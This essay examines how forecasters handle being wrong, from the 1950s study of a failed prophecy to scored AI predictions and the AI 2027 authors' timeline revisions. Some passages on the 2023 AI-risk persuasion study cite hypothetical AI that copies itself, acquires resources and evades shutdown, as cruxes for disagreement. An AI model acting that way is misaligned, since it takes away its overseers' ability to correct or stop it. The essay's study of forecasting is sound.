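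Writers on people's refusal to admit mistakes often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had told her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group under false pretenses. They reported that the group had shown little interest in recruits until the saucers failed to come. Martin then announced a "Christmas message" that the believers had spread so much light that the flood had been canceled. In the book's account, the group kept its faith, sought out the press and tried to win converts. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people relieve the discomfort of a contradicted belief by finding new support for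 it.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) checked this story against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the period, and found that Martin's group had been recruiting for months. Her follower Charles Laughead sent out the prophecy in August, and a magazine printed it in September, though *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently nobody printed it. On December 18, before the deadline, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The book also applies different standards to similar events. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book counts this as part of a period of little recruitment. On December 18, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of the group's recruiting energy.

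The researchers also helped produce the behavior they reported. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. After the saucers failed to appear, he dismissed Martin's first explanation and walked out. When Laughead followed him, Riecken pretended to waver and so elicited Laughead's speech about having given up too much to doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the Christmas message.

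The group then broke up, and Kelly concludes that the belief died quickly. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on to teach for decades, and the 24 volumes her later students compiled contain no defense of the prophecy. Other researchers who watched failed prophecies, among them Hardyck and Braden in 1962, mostly saw no burst of recruiting either.

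Kelly's evidence against the book's before-and-after story is strong, but his claim that the believers simply gave up is weaker. He concedes that they acted for several days as if the prophecy had been true, and that he found no formal recantation by Laughead or his wife. Martin's remark to the magazine is also hard to count as a recantation, because she was changing what the prediction had meant, as was Laughead when he suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported that not everyone agrees the archive overturns the older work. Dissonance theory also rests on laboratory experiments that Kelly doesn't examine.

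The case is a poor basis for predicting what AI forecasters will do, but people who study them could make the same mistake as Festinger and his colleagues, who expected believers to double down and classified ambiguous episodes to fit that expectation. Kelly adds that scholars of religion have overestimated how often groups survive a failed prophecy, because groups that collapse leave fewer traces. Commentators who change their minds about AI and stop writing about it would be just as easy to miss.

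### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

One experiment comes close to the disputes in this field. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament on threats to human survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) argued for four months without changing one another's views much. Critics suggested that the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the case for AI risk. So the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

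The organizers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put it below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls, about 35 of them moderated, in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

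The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved by similar proportions when measured in odds, although at first glance only the concerned group's seems to have moved. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, which left the concerned group's at about 200 times the sceptics'. Argument did not cause all of the movement. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of policymakers and the public.

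Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well. In a survey at the end, each side summarized the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer.

The participants spent much of their time looking for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about catastrophe if it happened. The organizers used these estimates to calculate how much the disagreement should shrink, on average, once the answer was known.

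The best crux for bringing people's views closer together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. The report works through one typical pair, a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
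| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake currently disagree by nearly 23 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points. If they don't, it will narrow to about 19. Weighted by how likely each result is, the expected gap is only about one point smaller than the current one. That reduction comes mainly from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing, rather than from Blake becoming more worried if they find the abilities.

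Several popular topics would have changed forecasts even less. The median member of each group said that faster US economic growth by 2030 would make no difference to their forecast. A question labeled "AI solving novel math problems" would also have had little effect. The median concerned participant would put catastrophe at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. AI has since solved famous open problems, but by their 2023 answers, this gives neither group much reason to change its forecast of catastrophe.

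Participants sometimes even disagreed about whether an event would raise or lower the risk. Ten said a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy by 2070 would raise it, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very capable AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

### What the failure to converge says about good faith

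Arithmetic partly explains the sceptics' small movements, since anyone who starts at 0.1% should rarely expect to reach even 1%. Many of them also named events that would move them that far, which people who intend never to change their minds don't usually do. The median sceptic said that finding an AI that copied itself and evaded shutdown would raise their estimate to 1%, ten times their starting figure, and gave such a finding a 1% chance. The concerned group did the same, saying their estimate would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem accepted a theoretical solution to it.

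The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted demonstrations. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. Most of their disagreement about risk was over how soon a disaster might happen, and the gap between their forecasts was much smaller over a thousand years. For that period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being.

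For each group, the most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have lowered its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it wouldn't affect them. One explained that if these researchers couldn't persuade them now, there was little reason to follow them if they changed their minds. That is consistent, since it discounts the researchers' views in both directions, but if everyone waits for their own side to move first, both sides can stay where they are for a long time. To explain the earlier tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence when the risk of embarrassment is decades away.

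The collaboration can't settle the matter, because it tested how people respond to arguments, and no one in it had yet been wrong about anything. The participants made the same kind of reputational bet as Tetlock's experts, who also stated sensible likelihoods in advance and then, after losing, mostly didn't pay up. Most of these bets come due in 2030. (Later forecasting panels have already produced some answers about progress in AI.)

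### When a defense is a good argument

Tetlock's list makes defenses easy to recognize, so people may be tempted to reject them without checking whether they are true. In 1995, Quebec voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. Suppose one expert had given independence a 60% chance, and another had given it 5% because they thought it had negligible support. Independence lost, so the second expert gets the better score under simple scoring. If the first expert then says, "It nearly happened," that is a textbook defense, but it is also correct. The narrow margin is evidence that the first expert had the better theory of how strong the movement was.

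The argument sounds the same whether the near miss was real or imaginary, so an outsider has to check the vote. They should also look at the second expert, who has just as much reason to mention the margin but, if Tetlock is right, is much less likely to do so.

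## Forecasts written down in advance and how they scored

Nobody can score a forecast without a date, a criterion, a judge and a probability, and most public predictions about AI lack at least one of these. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by Jessica Taylor, includes Elon Musk's 2024 remark that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. Musk gave a date but didn't say which tests would show whether he was right or who would run them, and "probably" could mean 55% or 95%.

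What a forecast means can depend on who judges the outcome. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, with superforecasters and members of the public answering alongside them. One question asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average expert answered 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. An expert who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 25%.

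The criterion for scoring a forecast can change while the forecast is still open. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. On June 12, 2026, its developer corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If some of those errors were in the official answers, models had been losing credit for correct answers, and part of any later rise in scores comes from the corrections.

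The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Those forecasts score about 0.95 and 0.84. When the question is about a quantity, such as a benchmark score, LEAP asks forecasters for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Half of all results should land between the 25th and the 75th.

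### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and reached the conclusion in his title, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he sits on the LEAP panel himself. But readers can check many of his figures against LEAP's own reports.

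| Question | Median forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 41% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50%, Todd 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
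| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, Todd $225 billion for the leading companies | $100 billion for the first two by July 2026 |

The errors were in the direction reported, but some of the reported details are wrong. On FrontierMath, the 2025 result fell just inside the median expert's middle range of 23% to 41%, while the 2026 result was far outside that range. The median expert had given only a 25% chance that the score would pass 93% even by 2030. Todd says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030. If he meant 2025, his forecast missed by nine points instead of sixty-two.

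LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on hard programming problems. In a LEAP survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the top score to be 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, though Todd gives 53%. A reader's comment under the Institute's post points out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. The best models had solved one each when the survey went out, so four more were enough to reach the median forecast about five years early.

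METR's 80% time horizon requires a model to complete four tasks in five instead of half. Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. By LEAP's numbers, the forecasters did slightly better. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about three and a half by December. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasters were roughly right about the size of the rise, but most of it came in under three weeks instead of eight months.

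The Institute partly caused one of the apparent misses. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the true figure as 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the panelists had seen a starting figure of 2%, from an early draft of a paper whose authors later revised their estimate to around 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series as the revised estimate, AI use grew by about 40% when the forecasters had expected it to double, so they overestimated growth even though their forecast for the level was too low.

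Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as expecting the slowest progress, followed by experts, and says only company leaders were too optimistic. The best evidence on superforecasters is the 2022 tournament, where they assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, compared with 24.6% for specialists. The gap is much smaller in LEAP, where superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on FrontierMath. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, predicting that AI would complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028 rather than 2030.

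The verdict on company leaders is less precise. Todd says that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what these leaders promised in six would have done pretty well, and that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Taking three times as long as promised isn't obviously a small error. But some of their claims proved more accurate than the replies to them. Forecasters on the LEAP panel cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, within "a year or year and a half". These are seven famous mathematics problems, of which people had solved one. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI published a computer-checked solution about twenty months after Hassabis spoke.

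The timing of Todd's scoring also biases the results. When a question asks for the highest score by the end of December, a forecast can be proven too low as soon as a score exceeds it, but it can't be proven too high until the year is over. Scoring such questions in October will therefore reveal many forecasts that were too low, while leaving open which were too high. For example, Todd concedes that his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. The bias can't explain FrontierMath, though, where AI had come close to Todd's 2030 figure four years early.

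### Mathematics, and how far people moved

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. We can't tell from the median alone how likely the researchers thought a solution was by then, but if a typical respondent assumed the same chance every year, they would have put it at about 4%.

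LEAP's experts were less far off nine months later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd had said 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". The prize rules may explain some of the low numbers. Some forecasters pointed out that nobody can collect the prize until two years after publication, and took this to rule out the early dates whatever AI could do. Others doubted AI's abilities, writing that language models match patterns and can't produce the new concepts such problems need.

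The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives partial evidence of how much people changed their minds after a miss like that. It reports a survey from April and May, after the benchmark surprises of 2025 but before the autumn's mathematics results. For the first time, the survey repeated a question that panelists had answered nine months earlier, on how much AI will matter by 2040. They used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture.

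Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes were in the right direction but mostly small, with about three-quarters of participants staying within one level of their old answer. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts. We can't tell whether participants moved enough without knowing how relevant each of them thought a 2025 benchmark was to society in 2040. The public had been furthest off on FrontierMath and moved least, as one might expect if most of them never heard the result.

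The same survey's dates for AGI attracted more attention, but the Institute gives no earlier answers to compare them with. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, which each group's median put at 80%. If the remaining 20% counts as "later or never", the median expert's 50% date moves from 2050 to roughly 2057, based on a straight line between that date and their 75% date of 2065. The survey also sets a strict standard for AGI. AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, and over half of the panel must agree that it has. A panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit that AI has met the standard should give a later date than the one they privately expect.

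### Why a review of 2025 found the opposite

Taylor reviewed twelve predictions about 2025 and judged one correct, one partly correct and ten wrong. The correct one was Gary Marcus's pessimistic prediction about a set of tasks he had bet on. Nine of the wrong predictions overestimated AI, including Dario Amodei's forecast of how much code it would write. Taylor made the tenth and judged it "False; I underestimated LLM progress".

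Much of the conflict with Todd comes from how the predictions were selected. Taylor used a convenience sample, and warns that people who make notable predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from it. The same problem affects AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026, one of its five settled predictions had come true. Few people post online to predict that little will happen by the end of the year. LEAP asks all its participants the same question, so it also captures forecasts of little change. But it has its own selection problem, because people who write forecasting questions prefer benchmarks on which AI still does badly and companies are working hard, and those have the most room to rise.

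A prediction's score also depends on its deadline. One of the twelve predictions Taylor checked was Aidan McLau's, which gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It is the only one of the twelve with a numerical probability, and Taylor correctly marks it false. OpenAI published its solution about eight months after the deadline. A researcher who expected a solution in 2054 scores much better on McLau's question, even though McLau was closer to the actual date by more than 25 years. A review that checks one-year predictions at the end of the year will record many such near misses as plain failures.

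Accuracy also varied by type of outcome. Todd's big misses were on benchmarks and revenue, while Taylor's failures include a prediction that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected jobs and GDP to change little by now, and they have changed little. The same split appears among the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed. In late 2024 they forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. They expected three AI companies to have $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the companies had $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

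These people mostly had short timelines, and even they expected only about half the revenue. So revenue doesn't belong with jobs and GDP as evidence that AI's effects lag behind its test scores. The forecast for jobs can't be scored yet. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend had continued. Even that result wouldn't show how much of the difference was due to AI.

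Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, so forecasters are not timid about technology in general. The specialists expected such machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

### Ten predictions in pairs

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in that survey of 421, published ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. In each of five fields, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of completing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing a harder one. Cotra reviewed all ten predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026*.

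| Field | 80% task | August verdict | 20% task | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not achieved |
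| Game design | Make a trashy two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | Make a very good ten-hour text game | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Cotra therefore expected AI to manage four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. The probability of exactly four successes on the easier tasks is 41% for a forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, and 26% for one whose 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so even a result that matched her expectation exactly would be very weak evidence of good calibration.

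Treating a 20% forecast as an 80% forecast that the event won't happen gives ten items instead of five, but that doesn't help much. The calibrated forecaster gets at least six of the ten right 97% of the time, and the overconfident one does so 63% of the time. The ten items also aren't independent, since one unexpectedly good model would affect most of them at once. Telling these two forecasters apart with any confidence would take dozens of unrelated questions.

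The pairs show the direction of a forecaster's errors, which a pooled count would hide. Easier tasks will fail if the forecaster expects too much of AI, and harder ones will succeed if the forecaster expects too little. Cotra thinks AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and video and logistics roughly on schedule. Even so, AI could easily finish with all five easier tasks and one harder one, which would score as nine right out of ten, because a yes-or-no question with a December deadline doesn't record whether AI managed a task in May or on New Year's Eve.

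The exercise also shows how much scoring depends on judgment. Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and they disagreed about the child's party. AI agents had proved more than a dozen open results in mathematics, but readers doubted that the agents could explain them well enough for a journal, so a prediction that Cotra had thought was clearly beaten became ambiguous. The wording of the Slay the Spire task also changed slightly, from a top player in January to a top player with 50 hours of practice in August. That made the task easier, but AI still hadn't managed it, so the change didn't affect the score, though it could have in a closer case.

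### A good score and an open mind

A good score doesn't prove that a forecaster follows the evidence. After 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with a rule that always predicts no change. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat this rule, which ignores all evidence, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Participants' short-run accuracy also had no detectable relation to their views on the risk of human extinction, so neither side of that debate can cite better scores as support.

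On the AI questions, someone who decided in 2023 that AI would beat every benchmark within two years, and then ignored all later evidence, would have looked brilliant in September 2026. In early 2025, Todd could see that progress had sped up the year before, but not whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was a sensible response to the evidence he had, but it did worse than the fixed 2023 view would have.

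Todd published this explanation and a second one along with his scores. The second was that he hadn't fully taken in that, on a steady trend, a benchmark score going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one going from 10% to 20%. He had been treating it more like a step from 10% to 12%. This second explanation is more useful than a bare admission of error or an appeal to bad luck because others can test it. If it is right, his worst errors should be on benchmarks where AI started with very low scores, and his forecasts should improve once he stops making the mistake. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025. His LiveCodeBench forecast, which missed badly, dates from November or December of that year, so it hardly counts either way. His time-horizon forecast came later and seems to be on track, but that is only one success.

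Todd's admission was also fairly easy to make, because his error makes his main claim look stronger. He had argued that AGI might come soon, critics accused him of believing company hype, and he now reports that he was too cautious. Cotra had a harder admission to make in January, when she reported that benchmarks had risen more slowly in 2025 than she had predicted, since she takes the risk of an imminent intelligence explosion seriously. In August, when she had instead underestimated progress, she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. She explained that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

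## A forecast revised in both directions: the AI 2027 authors

Cotra found errors in both directions within a single year of her own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have a longer record of the same kind. They moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, explaining their reasons as they went. If they treat evidence of fast and slow progress equally, that should be visible in their revisions and the reasons they gave.

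The table lists their medians. The entries before April 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's history of its own views, which it compiled after newspapers confused its modes with its medians.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | AGI | 2027 → 2028 | 2032 → 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: early dates from the group's first model |
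| July–August 2025 | AGI | 2028 → end of 2029 | 2031 → 2033 | Kokotajlo: a talk with Ryan Greenblatt about a year without big jumps. Lifland: corrections to the model, and a METR study in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025–January 2026 | AGI | end of 2029 → December 2030 | 2033 → January 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; a new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | late 2029 → mid-2028 | early 2032 → mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents |
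| August 2026 | AC | mid-2028 → November 2027 | mid-2030 → January 2030 | New methods using coding speedup and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | end of 2028 → 2027 | after 2028 → 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The largest shift of 2025 came in December, when the group published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The authors' own median forecasts for AGI changed less. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Kokotajlo had made most of his change by November, before the model came out.

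The milestones change partway down the table, which makes the revisions hard to compare. The original model forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The Automated Coder is a somewhat easier target. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for an Automated Coder was early 2032 the following January. Because the second target was easier, the delay for the same milestone would be longer than the two years between these medians. In November 2026 the milestone changed again, to a Superhuman AI Researcher. The forecast moved earlier even though this is a later and harder milestone than an Automated Coder.

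One target, AGI, stayed the same. The group defines it as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026 the group moved its median dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier, and in November its members put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo has the shortest timelines of the group, so he is presumably near the top of that range. That would put him roughly back at his view from late 2022 to early 2025, when his median was 2027.

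### What a critic changed

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the calculations behind the scenario's dates. One of the group's two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. It gave a 45% weight to the possibility that growth keeps speeding up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and so on, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

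4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The starting time horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so an AI that could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. titotal thought this was absurd. The group answered that anyone who lowers the starting point should also assume a longer first doubling time, because the difficulty of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That removes the absurdity, but the modeler then has to guess where today's AI is on the curve.

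titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it didn't reproduce the past. The main cause was a bug. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in December 2025, the group reported that fixing the bug moved the median for a superhuman coder back nine months. All the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few of the group's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

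Lifland was slower to accept how much this mattered. In his first reply, in June, he said the criticisms would not significantly move the group's overall median. He later added a note that they plausibly would, and in July he pushed his own AGI median back two years, partly because of the corrections. He also apologized for updating the published model without announcing it. The December reply still disputed most of titotal's points, objected to the word "bad", and described errors of this size as normal in a young field. The group defended its reputation, but it also published the number that hurt it, and Lifland changed his forecast.

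On accelerating growth, the group revised in the opposite direction and decided that 45% had been too low. It argues that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, growth must eventually be faster than exponential. This is a good argument that growth will accelerate, but it doesn't show when. Lifland's guess that the acceleration becomes substantial at tasks lasting weeks to months is based on his own experience of coding projects.

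titotal had a broader objection, that precise yearly forecasts from shaky models make people overconfident. Lifland replied that people can't avoid assuming some timeline. Someone who decides to go to law school without thinking about AI is implicitly betting that AGI is far off. This is a fair defense of making forecasts, although it doesn't show that this model was better than a rough guess.

### Earlier again in 2026

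In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier, citing both new data and their own judgment. METR had released a new version of its test suite and results for three newer models. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need (at 80% reliability) from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. It also risks counting Opus 4.6 twice, since the model's test result was already part of the trend. Lowering the requirement is justified only if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its time horizon implied.

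By August, the group had a method that didn't need this number. They estimate the "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the results for other inputs.

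| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The low figure came from a METR study, and Kokotajlo discounted it because METR itself thought it was biased downward, since people who found AI useful had been less willing to take part. He discounted the higher survey figure because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. His figure of 2 is about the geometric mean of the two. This is the clearest example in the record of someone being equally sceptical of evidence on both sides.

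Kokotajlo was less careful when the AI Futures Project's three methods for forecasting when an automated coder (AC) would arrive, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him similar answers. He took this as a reason for more confidence because the methods had agreed "independently", but he had chosen the main inputs for all three. The group admits that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs.

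The group also grades *AI 2027* against events. In February 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70–90%. At 75% of that pace, an AC due at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 28 months and arrive in the summer of 2027. The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because in August the group dropped some older predictions and began to score public and internal uplift separately. It acknowledged a miss on China, which had not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. Its worst error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey showed no change, but the group thought AI did "seem much more salient" than a year earlier and wondered whether it had picked a bad measure. That may be right, but a forecaster who doubts a measure after a miss should also say which measure to use next time.

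Lifland and colleagues called the August revision "slightly shorter", which understates the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. His median for an AC was about 27 months away in April and 15 months away in August, so the forecast date moved about eight months earlier. The group also clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier materials had implied an allowance for other delays, such as government intervention, though some members hadn't made one. For any member who had, removing it would make the forecast date earlier without any new evidence about AI.

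### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

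Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested this number might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the evidence for this share, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

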